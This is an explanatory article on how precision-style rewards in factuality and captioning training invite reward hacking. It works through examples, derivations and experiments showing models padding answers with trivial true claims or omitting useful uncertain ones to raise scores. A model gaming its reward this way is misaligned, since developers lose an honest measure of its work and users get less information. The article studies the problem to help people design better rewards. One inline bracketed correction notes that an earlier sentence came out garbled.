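# How fraction-based rewards invite padding and omission

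## What is a fraction-based reward, and why use one?

A fraction-based reward is a training score computed by dividing one count by another. In work on factuality, which tries to make language models state fewer false things, a checking program usually splits a model's answer into claims, which are single statements that can be checked. It then computes P = S/T, where S is the number of claims supported by a chosen body of evidence and T is the total number of claims. Developers use similar fractions to score image captions, summaries and some kinds of code output.

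Suppose someone asks a model about a little-known nineteenth-century engineer. The answer makes ten claims, seven of them supported, so it scores 0.7. The intended way to raise the score is to get the other three right, but there are two easier ways. The model can add ten statements that nobody would dispute, such as that the engineer was a person or that bridges carry traffic. This raises the score to 17/20, or 0.85, without fixing any of the three errors. Or the model can delete the three doubtful claims and score 7/7. A model rarely knows exactly which of its claims are wrong, so in practice it would probably delete a few correct ones too. If it deletes five claims, two of them correct, it still scores a perfect 5/5, but the reader loses two true facts.

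### What a reward does in training

A language model draws each word at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can give different answers. In reinforcement learning, the trainer draws some answers, scores them, and adjusts the model to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) writes the core of this update as the direction to move the model's parameters to make an output more likely, multiplied by a number for how good the output was. A positive number makes the output more likely, and a negative number makes it less likely.

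That number is usually the score relative to an average. One widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), draws a group of answers to the same prompt and subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score. Suppose four answers about the engineer score 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0, where the last is the version with the doubtful claims deleted. The mean is 0.75, so the first three get −0.15, −0.05 and −0.05, and the last gets +0.25. The calculation doesn't take into account why the last answer scored higher. Over thousands of prompts, training will reinforce whatever habit tends to produce higher fractions, whether that is recalling facts better or leaving them out.

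Reward hacking occurs when the measured reward rises without any improvement in what its designers meant to measure. The model need not intend it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, trace it to compression: a scorer gives many different behaviors the same number, and training gradually shifts the model toward whichever of them is easiest to produce. Under a fraction-based reward, for example, a well-researched answer with ten claims and a cautious one with five both score 1.0 if every claim is correct.

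A second way to train on a score is to generate answers in advance, use the score to pick a better and a worse answer to each prompt, and train the model to favor the better one. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is the standard method for this. It uses the fraction only to rank answers, not to weight fresh samples. As the model changes, the answers in the pairs become less like the ones it would now write.

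The difference greatly affects how strongly training optimizes the score. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model both ways in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. Accuracy on a mathematics benchmark rose from 47.4 percent to 53.7 percent with pairs fixed in advance, and to about 58 percent when the model generated fresh answers at every step. The gap was wider on open-ended instructions, where DPO won 53.2 percent of comparisons on a standard test with fixed pairs and 83.1 percent with fresh pairs (GRPO won 75.2 percent). Most of the gain therefore came from using fresh samples, and little from the choice of algorithm. These experiments did not use factuality fractions, but a method that optimizes a good score more strongly would probably do the same with a flawed one.

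Ranked pairs have the same problem. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers per prompt and paired the two with the largest gap in P, provided the gap was above 0.1. They also had to require that the two answers differ in length by no more than a tenth. More factual answers tend to be shorter because they leave out non-factual statements, so without the length rule, DPO trains the model to give much shorter answers.

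### Extract, then verify

Most factuality fractions are computed by splitting the output into claims, retrieving evidence for each one, labeling each claim, and dividing the number of supported claims by the total. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) set this pattern using biographies written by models. A language model split each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each. A ChatGPT biography had about 35 of them. Human annotators checked each fact against Wikipedia, at a cost of about $4 per biography. ChatGPT scored 58.3 percent, the older InstructGPT 42.5, and the search engine Perplexity AI 71.5. To avoid the cost, Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, which retrieves Wikipedia passages and has a language model judge whether each fact is true or false. For each of the three systems, the best variant came within two percentage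 points of the human score.

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator that Wei and colleagues published in 2024, replaced Wikipedia with Google Search to handle questions on any subject. It also added steps to rewrite vague claims ("he won it twice") so that they stand alone, and to discard claims not worth checking.

Later that year, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found in *VERISCORE* that SAFE extracts nearly everything, including "3.2 is a number." It also splits statements too finely. From one statement about Longwood House, it extracted the claims that the house is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. Their tool, VeriScore, extracts only claims about an event or a state that an outside source could confirm. It searches for each claim and uses up to ten results. Annotators preferred its lists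 of claims to SAFE's 93 percent of the time.

"Supported" and "true" mean different things. When Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results, the results backed 55 percent, contradicted under 3 percent, and were inconclusive for about 42 percent. VeriScore labels both contradicted and inconclusive claims "unsupported", so a low score often means only that the search was inconclusive.

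Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, audited 300 of VeriScore's labels by hand. Where their two annotators agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97 percent of the claims it accepted but only 65 percent of those it rejected. This error is tolerable in measurement, since it makes every model look somewhat worse than it is. It seems more worrying in a training signal, because an obscure truth lowers the model's reward as much as an invention does, while well-documented platitudes are safe.

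[Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "As a training signal it is more worrying, because an obscure truth costs the model as much as an invention does, and well-documented platitudes are safe."]

These pipelines were long too slow for online training. The original VeriScore takes about two minutes per answer. Chen and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel, which is fast enough to score answers while the model trains. Earlier work mostly used the fractions to rank pairs of answers. For example, a 2024 method called FLAME ranks answers to factual questions by S/T.

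### Why designers choose fractions

A fraction-based reward gives partial credit, which works better for long answers than passing or failing the whole answer. Min and colleagues give the example of two biographies, one with 66.7 percent of its facts supported and one with 10 percent. A rule that requires full support gives both zero. This is a bigger problem in training. If each of 35 facts independently has a 90 percent chance of being right, only about one biography in forty is free of errors. In most groups of sampled answers, every answer would then score zero, the same as the group's average, and GRPO would learn nothing from the prompt. With partial credit, the scores nearly always differ, so GRPO can learn from them.

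Fractions also allow comparison between answers of different lengths. Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, two small open models from 2023, both scored around 40 percent on FActScore's automatic version, but Alpaca averaged 17 facts per biography and Vicuna 46. That is roughly 7 supported and 10 unsupported facts for Alpaca, and 18 supported and 27 unsupported for Vicuna. A count of errors would make Vicuna look far worse merely for writing more, and a count of supported facts would make it look far better. By the fraction, the two models are about equal. Whether they should be rated equal depends on what the reader wanted, and the fraction alone doesn't include the counts needed to decide.

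A fraction is also convenient. It stays between 0 and 1, so one extremely long answer cannot dominate an update, and a designer can sensibly add other terms to it. Chen and colleagues add a bonus of 0.1 when a judge model prefers the answer to a reference answer. A bonus that small would matter little if the main term had no upper limit. S/T also doesn't require a list of what a good answer should contain, which nobody has for most open-ended questions.

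### Precision, recall and the two shortcuts

P is the answer's *precision*, the share of what it said that the evidence supports. The *error rate* is 1 − P. *Recall*, or coverage, is the share of what the answer should have said that it did say correctly. If a good answer about the engineer needs twelve facts, and the seven supported claims are all among them, recall is 7/12, or 0.58. Adding ten trivial truths leaves it at 0.58. Deleting five claims, two of them correct, lowers it to 5/12, or 0.42, while precision reads 1.0. (Many newer scores combine the two into a single number called F1.)

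A *filler claim* is true but trivial, repeated or irrelevant to the request, and *padding* means adding filler claims to raise a score. Padding works by *dilution*, which lowers the error rate by increasing the total number of claims without reducing the number of errors. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note that a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times can earn a perfect score. They also found that models trained to produce obvious or repetitive text easily score above 80 percent without conveying substantial knowledge.

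*Omission* means leaving out claims that might be wrong, including useful ones. It can be hard to spot because every remaining sentence may be correct. Min and colleagues show a short biography of Mary I of England that has high precision but mentions her exclusion from the line of succession without explaining how she got back into it and became queen. Omission is also easy. Chen and colleagues observe that a model can produce one correct fact much more easily than fifty without an error, and both answers have perfect precision.

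Designers usually hope to improve *grounding*, the extent to which the evidence determines what a model asserts. A rough test is to change the evidence and see whether the answer changes with it. A padding sentence such as "The engineer was a person" would stay the same however the documents changed, so padding doesn't improve grounding. The effect of omission is less clear-cut. The remaining text is better supported on average, but the model may be no better at using evidence than before.

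### Who controls the denominator?

The model controls the denominator of S/T because T counts the claims the model chose to make, whereas in a school exam the teacher sets the number of questions. Padding and omission both depend on the model's control of T, and the question of who controls the denominator arises with every fraction-based reward.

The model does not have sole control of the fraction, because the extractor determines what counts as a claim, as the four claims about Longwood House show. The extractor is also inconsistent. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore's scoring twice on the same answers, they got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. Designers' rules for odd cases also affect the fraction. In FActScore's human-labeled results, facts that annotators marked irrelevant stay in the denominator and receive no credit, so padding with off-topic material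 would lower the score. VeriScore has no such rule and gives full credit to a supported claim even if it is unrelated to the question.

FActScore leaves refusals out of its average, and ChatGPT declined 14.2 percent of the prompts. Counting each refusal as zero would lower its score from 58.3 to 50.0. This choice made a much larger difference for FAITH, one of the methods that Amatya and colleagues retrained, because most of its answers were too short to contain any claims to extract. On one set of instructions, its precision was 0.101 with those answers scored as zero and 0.781 with them excluded.

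A model can't change the denominator of recall, which is the number of facts the answer should have included. But someone has to decide which facts those are, and Min and colleagues left that to future work.

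## When does adding or cutting a claim raise the score?

Suppose an answer has T claims, of which the checker will support S on average, and the model could add one more claim that the checker will support with probability p. The extra claim adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, p to the numerator. Expected precision goes from S/T to (S + p)/(T + 1), and the difference is

(S + p)/(T + 1) − S/T = (p − S/T)/(T + 1).

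So adding the claim raises expected precision exactly when p > S/T. By the same subtraction, removing a claim already in the answer changes expected precision by (S/T − p)/(T − 1), so cutting it raises expected precision exactly when p < S/T. All averages work this way. For example, a new pupil raises a class's average height only if the pupil is taller than that average.

In the engineer's biography, 7 of 10 claims are supported, for a score of 0.7. Adding a claim with a 60 percent chance of being right lowers the expected score to 7.6/11, or 0.691, and adding one with an 80 percent chance raises it to 7.8/11, or 0.709. The 60 percent claim is more likely true than false, and a reader might well want it included with a "probably", but the model's expected score is higher if it leaves the claim out.

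### The bar depends on the rest of the answer

The threshold S/T is the score of the rest of the answer, so the same claim can be worth adding to a bad answer and worth deleting from a good one. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's precision fell from about 80 percent in biographies of the best-known people to 16 percent in those of the most obscure. On average, a claim with an even chance of being right would lower the score of a typical biography in the first group and raise it considerably in the second. The score therefore encourages guessing most where the model knows least.

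Strictly, p is the chance that the checker accepts the claim, so it depends on the checker's evidence. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of the open web, the article supported only about two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. Precision fell by about twenty points for every method that wrote long answers. This lowered the bar a claim must clear to raise the score, but p stayed high for facts that an encyclopedia would print and lost most of its value for facts from a local newspaper. Training against Wikipedia alone would therefore tend to reward a model for omitting the newspaper facts, even when it had high confidence in them.

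Models also write sentences, not single claims. ChatGPT's sentences held 4.4 atomic facts on average in Min and colleagues' data, and 40 percent of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. The rule carries over with one change: adding a block of claims pays when the average p of the block is above S/T. A guessed date with a 30 percent chance of being right can therefore ride along in a sentence with three certain facts, since the four average 0.825. (The sentence would score better still without the date.)

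Expected precision is the average of the p's, so for a fixed set of claims it stays the same whether or not errors cluster. It can change, however, if one claim affects the next. All three systems that Min and colleagues studied were markedly less accurate later in an answer. They suggest this is likely because training data mention the facts that come first, such as nationality and profession, more often, and because an early mistake leads to later ones. In either case, the last few claims tend to be less accurate than the answer's average, so stopping early is an easy way to raise the score.

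If accuracy falls steadily from the first claim to the last, cutting the last claim always raises the average accuracy of the rest, until only one claim is left. More generally, an average can't exceed the largest value in it. So if the model doesn't have to include anything in particular, the answer with the highest expected precision is its single most certain claim, though several equally certain claims would tie with it. The model in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) moved in this direction during training, minimizing errors by giving overly brief or uninformative answers.

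### Padding with certain claims

A filler claim is almost certain to be correct (p close to 1), so adding one raises the expected score of any answer that contains an error. Adding k fillers that are certain to be correct changes the score from S/T to (S + k)/(T + k).

A padded answer reaches a target error rate when its total number of claims equals its number of errors divided by that rate, so halving the rate requires doubling the length. The engineer's biography has three errors among its ten original claims. To score 0.95, it needs an error rate of 0.05, which means 3/0.05 = 60 claims, 50 of them filler. A score of 0.90 takes 20 fillers, and 0.99 takes 290.

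The gains shrink quickly, from 0.027 for the first filler to 0.0008 for the fiftieth, but they never turn negative. Stopping the padding therefore requires something outside the fraction, such as a length limit or a second term in the reward. If the fillers are less reliable and the checker accepts only 97 percent of them, padding cannot raise the score past 0.97.

Fillers don't have to be new statements. Amatya and colleagues give an example in which VeriScore extracted both "was a community leader" and "was an community leader" from one biography and credited both. In another example, it accepted bare song titles from a list as supported claims.

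A mistake also lowers precision less in a longer answer. Turning one correct claim into a wrong one lowers precision by 1/T, which is 0.1 in a ten-claim answer and 0.01 in a hundred-claim answer. The version of GRPO that Chen and colleagues use subtracts the group's mean score without rescaling further, so the same mistake produces a tenth of the training signal in the longer answer. Versions that also divide by the spread of scores within the group would partly offset this reduction.

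Adding a wrong claim to an answer with T claims and precision P lowers the score by P/(T + 1), and adding a correct one raises it by (1 − P)/(T + 1). The loss is P/(1 − P) times the gain, regardless of the answer's length. At P = 0.5 an error cancels one correct claim, and at P = 0.9 it cancels nine. A single claim therefore has little effect on the score of a long, padded answer, but if that score is high, adding a doubtful claim still lowers it on average.

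### The rising bar

The marginal rule compares a claim with the current score, which changes with every claim added or cut. Finding the set of claims with the highest ratio overall is a problem in *fractional programming*, the branch of optimization that deals with ratios. *Accelerated Dinkelbach method* (2025) dates the field's formal start to 1962, when Charnes and Cooper studied ratios of linear functions. The most useful result here comes from Dinkelbach's *On Nonlinear Fractional Programming* (1967), which builds an algorithm on Jagannathan's earlier theorem connecting ratio problems to problems without a ratio.

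For claims, the theorem can be proved in a few lines. Let b be the highest expected precision that any permitted answer can reach. Every permitted answer has S/T ≤ b, so S − bT ≤ 0, with equality only for the best answers. An answer that maximizes S − bT therefore also maximizes S/T. Each claim contributes p − b to S − bT, so maximizing the fraction amounts to scoring each claim separately. An optional claim is worth including if p is above b.

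Since b isn't known in advance, Dinkelbach's method finds it by repeated guessing:

1. Start with a guess for b, such as the precision of some permitted answer.
2. Choose the claims that maximize S − bT.
3. If that maximum is zero, stop. Otherwise, take the precision of the chosen answer as the new b and return to step 2.

Matsui, Saruwatari and Shigeno (1992), in *An Analysis of Dinkelbach's Algorithm for 0-1 Fractional Programming Problems*, studied the case where each item, like a claim, is either included or left out. They minimize a ratio, so their guess falls every round until it reaches the optimum, whereas in maximization it rises. They proved that the number of rounds grows at most logarithmically with the number of items and the largest coefficient. Schaible's *Fractional Programming. II, On Dinkelbach's Algorithm* (1976) had already shown that the method converges superlinearly,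 meaning that the remaining error shrinks by an ever larger factor.

Training a language model with GRPO somewhat resembles this algorithm without running it. GRPO reinforces answers that score above their group's average. That average rises as the model's scores rise, so an answer scoring 0.75 may be reinforced early in training but discouraged later.

The same bar appears in the theory of classifiers, programs that label each item positive or negative. Including a claim is like labeling it positive. In *Consistent Binary Classification with Generalized Performance Metrics*, Koyejo, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) derived the best cut-off probability for a large family of ratios. For precision, the cut-off equals the highest attainable precision, and for F1 it is half the highest attainable F1. For recall it is zero, so labeling everything positive is best. For ordinary accuracy it is always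 one half. They checked the theorem on small artificial problems with ten possible inputs by trying all 1,024 labelings, and the best labeling matched the predicted cut-off.

*Consistent Multiclass Algorithms for Complex Metrics and Constraints* (Narasimhan, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2022) trains a classifier on a ratio by solving a series of ordinary problems with a fixed penalty for each kind of mistake, and adjusting the penalties between rounds. A designer who rewards precision is therefore also penalizing errors, but the size of the penalty changes with the model's performance. A fixed error penalty c would instead keep the bar for including a claim at c/(1 + c), whatever else the answer contained.

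### A worked example

Suppose a question requires four claims, and the model has a 60 percent chance of getting each one right. It could also add four useful but optional claims, with 90, 80, 70 and 50 percent chances of being right.

The required claims alone have an expected precision of 0.6, which is the first guess for b. Three of the optional claims have probabilities above 0.6. Including them raises the expected precision to (2.4 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7)/7 = 4.8/7, or 0.686. With b at 0.686, the same three still qualify, so the method stops. Leaving out the 0.7 claim would lower the expected precision to 0.683, and adding the 0.5 claim would lower it to 0.663.

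If the model adds ten fillers that are certain to be correct, keeping all three optional claims gives a score of 14.8/17, or 0.871, which becomes the new bar. The 0.8 and 0.7 claims fall below it, and dropping both raises the score to 13.3/15, or 0.887. The 0.9 claim is still just above this higher bar, so the method stops. The four required claims then contribute −1.147 to the sum S − bT, the fillers contribute +1.133, and the 0.9 claim contributes +0.013, for a total of zero apart from rounding.

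Padding has driven out two useful claims that were worth including before. Much less padding would have been enough to start the process:

| Certain fillers | Optional claims worth keeping | Expected precision | Expected true claims, excluding fillers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.686 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.729 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.811 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.887 | 3.3 |
| 13 | none | 0.906 | 2.4 |

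After one filler claim is added, keeping the 0.7 claim lowers the score. After thirteen, keeping any useful optional claim no longer raises the score. By then the score has risen from 0.686 to 0.906, while the expected number of true, useful claims has halved.

A model can therefore both pad and omit. Padding raises the score, which raises the threshold for including a claim, so omitting claims that used to be safe now raises the score further. A designer who looked only for short answers would miss this, because the padded answer has 17 claims, 13 of them fillers, while the honest one has seven.

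The example assumes that the four 0.6 claims are required. They are below the bar in every row, so the model would score higher without them. Something other than the fraction must therefore enforce the requirement, such as a judge that rejects answers that ignore the question. The example also assumes that fillers get full credit. FActScore's rule on irrelevant facts would stop off-topic padding, but not padding with trivial facts about the subject.

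### Smoothing the fraction

Three conventions that may look minor change these incentives. The first is adding a small constant to the denominator. Chen and colleagues use S/(T + 1) instead of S/T to avoid dividing by zero when an answer has no claims.

Amatya and colleagues point out that the smoothed form equals P × T/(T + 1), so at equal precision it favors the answer with more claims. If every claim is correct, an answer with one claim scores 0.5, an answer with ten scores 0.909, and an answer with fifty scores 0.980. Under plain precision, all three score 1.0.

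The smoothed form is equivalent to ordinary precision with one imaginary wrong claim in every answer, so adding a claim raises the score when p > S/(T + 1). For the engineer's biography, the threshold drops from 0.7 to 7/11, or 0.636, so adding a claim with a 65 percent chance of being right now raises the score. Stating only the most certain claim is also no longer the best answer. With nothing required and the four optional claims from the worked example, the model does best by stating three of them, which scores 2.4/4 = 0.6, compared with 0.45 for the 0.9 claim alone.

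This protection against omission deters one-line answers, but it weakens quickly as claims are added and hardly affects the choice between thirty and forty. Cutting claims can also still raise the score. For example, cutting the engineer's biography from 7/10 to 5/5 raises the smoothed score from 0.636 to 0.833.

Smoothing makes the padding problem slightly worse. Under plain precision, fillers don't raise the score of a flawless answer. Under the smoothed form, they reduce the imaginary error's share of the total, so adding ten fillers to a flawless five-claim answer raises its score from 0.833 to 0.938. Amatya and colleagues found that the reward built on this form did rise with the number of filler claims in an answer.

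A designer could add a number m larger than 1 to the denominator, making the reward S/(T + m). The bar for adding a claim is then also S/(T + m), which falls toward zero as m grows. When m is very large, the denominator is nearly constant, so the reward behaves almost like a plain count of supported claims.

### What does an empty answer score?

An answer with no claims has S = T = 0, and 0/0 is undefined, so whoever defines the reward must choose a score for this case. Refusals contain no claims, and vague text can also lack them. For example, VeriScore may extract nothing from "He had a long and varied career."

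If the designer gives empty answers a score of v, the model gains by answering whenever its best answer has an expected precision above v. With v = 0, any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than an empty answer, even if its chance of being right is only 5 percent. If the designer sets v = 1 because an empty answer contains no errors, no answer can score higher than an empty one. The smoothed form gives an empty answer a score of 0/(0 + 1) = 0, so the designer doesn't have to choose v.

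A third option is to exclude empty answers from the average. The marginal rule then applies again, this time to whole answers, so declining a question raises the average whenever the answer would have scored below that average. Suppose half of a model's questions are about famous people, on whom it scores 0.80, and half are about obscure people, on whom it scores 0.16. Its average is 0.48. If it declines every question about an obscure person, its average rises to 0.80 when refusals are excluded and falls to 0.40 when they count as zero.

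Comparisons between two models can have a similar gap. *It's All Training* (2026) reports a FActScore-style evaluation on 500 subjects from Wikipedia. Its significance test compares two models subject by subject and drops every subject on which either model made no checkable claims. If one model makes no claims about the hardest subjects, the test therefore ignores anything the other model got right about them.

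Excluding an empty answer from its GRPO group during training has the same effect on that answer as giving it the average score of the others. Either way, training neither reinforces nor discourages the answer. But training does discourage below-average attempts, so exclusion may favor empty answers on hard questions even though it never rewards them directly.

### Averaging or pooling

The last convention is how to combine several answers. Suppose one answer has 1 supported claim out of 1, and another has 10 out of 20. Averaging the two precisions gives (1.0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, while pooling the claims first gives 11/21, or about 0.524.

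Averaging gives each answer equal weight, so the one claim in the short answer counts as much as all twenty in the long one. Each answer therefore has its own bar, 1.0 for the short answer and 0.5 for the long one. Pooling weights every claim equally, so both answers share a bar of 0.524. Adding a claim with p = 0.6 to the short answer lowers the averaged score, while adding it to the long answer raises it. Either addition raises the pooled score to 0.527.

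*Consistent Classification with Generalized Metrics* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2019) proves a related result for classifiers that make several predictions at once. When the metric pools the predictions, the best classifier applies the same set of weights to all of them.

With a shared threshold, a model no longer scores best by guessing more freely about obscure people than about famous ones. But pooling also lets padding in one answer hide errors in another. If the model pads the short answer above with 100 claims that are certain to be true, that answer's precision stays at 1.0 and the average stays at 0.75, but the pooled score rises from 0.524 to 111/121, or 0.917. Empty answers don't affect the pooled score, since they add nothing to either total.

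Averaging scores by answer can give a very different result from pooling all claims. Amatya and colleagues average by answer and score empty answers as zero. On biographies, their untrained model gets 0.351 and FAITH gets 0.374, a lead of about two points. Their mean claim counts allow a rough pooled comparison. The untrained model averages about 12.0 supported claims out of 27.6, or 0.43, and FAITH averages 0.39 out of 0.60, or 0.65. Pooling would widen FAITH's lead to more than twenty points, even though it makes fewer than one claim per biography on average.

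Keeping answers separate also matters statistically, because claims about the same person tend to be right or wrong together. Twenty claims from one biography are therefore weaker evidence than twenty from different ones. For this reason, *It's All Training* computes its confidence intervals by resampling whole subjects. In reinforcement learning, the trainer usually scores each answer separately, so each answer has its own threshold for whether a claim raises the score, even if the developers later report a pooled figure.

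## What do image captioners learn from a hallucination rate?

An image captioner is a model that writes a description of a picture. Captioning is a convenient place to watch a fraction-based reward at work, because annotators have already listed the objects in many thousands of photographs, which makes both errors and omissions easy to count. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) introduced the usual score, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. A hallucinated object is one that the caption mentions but the image doesn't contain, and CHAIR has two forms:

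- CHAIRi = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned
- CHAIRs = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

CHAIRi is the error rate 1 − P, with mentioned objects as the claims.

One example is a picture of a woman on the phone. A captioner wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but the picture has no bench. The caption mentions three objects (person, cell phone and bench) and one is wrong, so its CHAIRi is 1/3 and its CHAIRs is 1. A second captioner wrote almost the same sentence without the bench and scored zero on both. For the two captions together, CHAIRi is 1/5 and CHAIRs is 1/2.

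Omission can improve both scores, since deleting the bench takes them to zero. Padding can improve only CHAIRi. If the woman also had a handbag, mentioning it would lower the first caption's CHAIRi from 0.33 to 0.25, but its CHAIRs would stay at 1.

CHAIR covers 80 object categories from COCO, a large collection of labeled everyday photographs. A program maps synonyms to these categories ("player" becomes "person") and ignores every other word. Neither form of CHAIR penalizes a caption for omitting an object. Rohrbach and colleagues acknowledged that missing an important object is also a failure, but argued that captions are summaries and needn't list everything. That was reasonable for the one-sentence captions of 2018. Depending on the model, between 7.4 and 17.7 percent of those captions contained a hallucinated object.

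They also found that reinforcement learning on CIDEr, a measure of similarity to human captions, often made hallucination worse. In one model, the share of captions with a hallucinated object rose from 8.4 to 13.6 percent. An obvious response is to include the hallucination rate in the reward.

### Longer captions have higher rates

Newer captioners can write whole paragraphs, and their CHAIR scores depend heavily on whether they do. Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, gave short and detailed prompts to two captioners:

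| Model | Prompt | CHAIRi (%) | CHAIRs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | Short caption | 2.43 | 3.13 |
| InstructBLIP | Detailed description | 27.01 | 60.91 |
| mPLUG-Owl | Short caption | 22.81 | 60.55 |
| mPLUG-Owl | Detailed description | 26.03 | 71.39 |

Changing one sentence of the prompt raised InstructBLIP's object-level hallucination rate elevenfold. mPLUG-Owl's rate hardly changed, perhaps because it wrote long captions with both prompts, but the comparison doesn't include caption lengths.

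CHAIRs rises with length partly because longer captions have more chances to contain an error. If every object had an independent 5 percent chance of being wrong, 14 percent of captions with three objects would contain an error, as would 40 percent of captions with ten. CHAIRi would be 5 percent in both cases. It rises with length only because objects mentioned later in a caption are more likely to be wrong.

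Objects named later in a caption are much less reliable than those named earlier. *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports results for the same LLaVA captioner with limits of 512 and 64 tokens (word pieces). The model always chose its most probable next token, so the short captions were the long ones cut off partway. Cutting them lowered CHAIRi, the share of named objects that are not in the image, from 12.9 to 6.2 percent. It lowered CHAIRs, the share of captions that name at least one such object, from 46.2 to 21.0 percent. Recall of the objects in the image also fell, from 80.3 to 66.3 percent.

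Truncation is a useful baseline for judging more complex methods. In *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, Sun, Atarashi and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognize words that depended little on the image, and used it to delete doubtful sentences. CHAIR, recall and length all fell further as they made the classifier stricter. One of their better settings had a CHAIRi of 6.4, a CHAIRs of 22.2 and a recall of 68.2, all within two points of what Xing and colleagues got by cutting captions off at 64 tokens. The two studies drew different samples of 500 COCO images, so the comparison is rough, but truncation alone seems to provide most of the classifier's apparent benefit.

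### Training on CHAIR

Nguyen and colleagues also ran the clearest experiment on CHAIR as a reward. They started from InstructBLIP, which joins an image encoder to Vicuna-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They froze the model and trained only a "soft prompt", a sequence of 20 adjustable vectors placed before the instruction, and a small component that estimates the expected reward. Together these amount to about 0.01 percent of the model's weights.

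The training images came from COCO, and the prompts were eight differently worded requests for a detailed description. For each image, the model wrote a caption of up to 150 tokens and received one score at the end. Training used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm related to GRPO. PPO compares each score with a learned estimate instead of a group average. The method also subtracts a penalty when the model's word probabilities drift from those of the original model, which helps keep the text fluent.

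They compared two rewards. One was 1 − CHAIRi, the precision of the objects mentioned. The other was F1, the harmonic mean of that precision and object recall. The last column below follows from the first two:

| Captioner | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | CHAIRs (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 72.9 | 71.3 | 60.9 | 0.72 |
| Trained on 1 − CHAIRi | 93.7 | 20.6 | 14.4 | 0.34 |
| Trained on F1 | 93.2 | 70.2 | 17.8 | 0.80 |

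Both rewards raised precision by about 20 points. The CHAIR reward also cost 51 points of recall, while the F1 reward cost one.

The reward is the only stated difference between the two runs, so the experiment isolates the effect of the recall term. It also shows that a captioner can be accurate without saying little, since the F1-trained captioner mentioned 70 percent of the objects and still reached a precision of 0.932, against 0.937 for the CHAIR-trained one. The CHAIR reward differs by only half a point between the two captioners, so it can't do much to steer a model toward the more useful one, and training with it produced the less useful one.

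The precision gain most likely came from abilities InstructBLIP already had, because a 20-vector prompt works more like a well-chosen instruction and probably can't improve the model's vision. This is an inference that the experiment doesn't test. Ordinary instructions also push captioners toward omission. When Nguyen and colleagues added written warnings such as "Please don't hallucinate the objects in the image", CHAIRi fell from 25.8 to 20.9 percent and recall fell from 71.3 to 63.1, without any training.

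The experiment used InstructBLIP, which dates from 2023, and a stronger captioner would start with fewer errors to remove. Each result comes from a single training run, although random variation is unlikely to explain a 50-point gap. The rewards cover only 80 categories, so a caption can invent a fence or a waterfall without penalty. They also use COCO's object lists, which most images don't have. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced those lists with the output of an object detector, the F1 reward still brought CHAIRi down to 7.8 percent, but they don't report recall for those runs. They also don't report the length of the captions that the CHAIR reward produced. With the F1 reward, captions shrank from 110 tokens to 81 with almost no loss of recall, so shorter captions don't always leave out objects.

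A later experiment with video is consistent with this. In *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a precision-only reward lowered recall on a standard test, while a recall-only reward gave the highest recall but lower precision than the combined reward.

### Long captions that mention less

Developers more often use CHAIR to rank captions for preference training than as a direct reward. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) introduced one such method, CHAIR-DPO. In *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, Lee (2026) tested the public CHAIR-DPO model and three others trained on different kinds of preference data. All four started from the same base captioner, LLaVA-1.5-7B.

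All four had lower hallucination rates and lower recall than the base. For CHAIR-DPO, CHAIRi fell from 14.4 to 3.9 percent and recall fell from 80.5 to 65.1. F1 over distinct objects was almost unchanged, at 76.9 before and 76.5 after. The loss of recall is far smaller than the 51 points lost under PPO, possibly because preference pairs fixed in advance exert weaker pressure, but the base models and training data also differ.

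Lee then asked how much of the improvement the base model could match just by stopping sooner. A captioner stops when it chooses a special end marker, and adding a constant to that marker's score makes it stop earlier. Lee increased the constant until the base model's recall fell to that of each trained model. At a recall of 65, the base model's CHAIRi was 6.3 percent, against 3.9 for CHAIR-DPO. Early stopping accounted for about three quarters of CHAIR-DPO's gain. For three of the four models, the share was between 58 and 86 percent across two sets of images. The fourth model's gain was too small to divide reliably. Omission alone doesn't explain the rest of the improvement, which remains when recall is equal.

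The trained models still wrote fairly long captions. CHAIR-DPO averaged 78 words, compared with 90 for the base model and 48 for the base model when its captions were stopped at the same recall as CHAIR-DPO's. CHAIR-DPO named 2.1 distinct object categories per caption instead of 3.2, and used some of the remaining words to mention the same objects again. When Lee forced the three models to write more, between 94 and 96 percent of the added object mentions were repeats, and the models recovered at most 9 percent of the recall they had lost.

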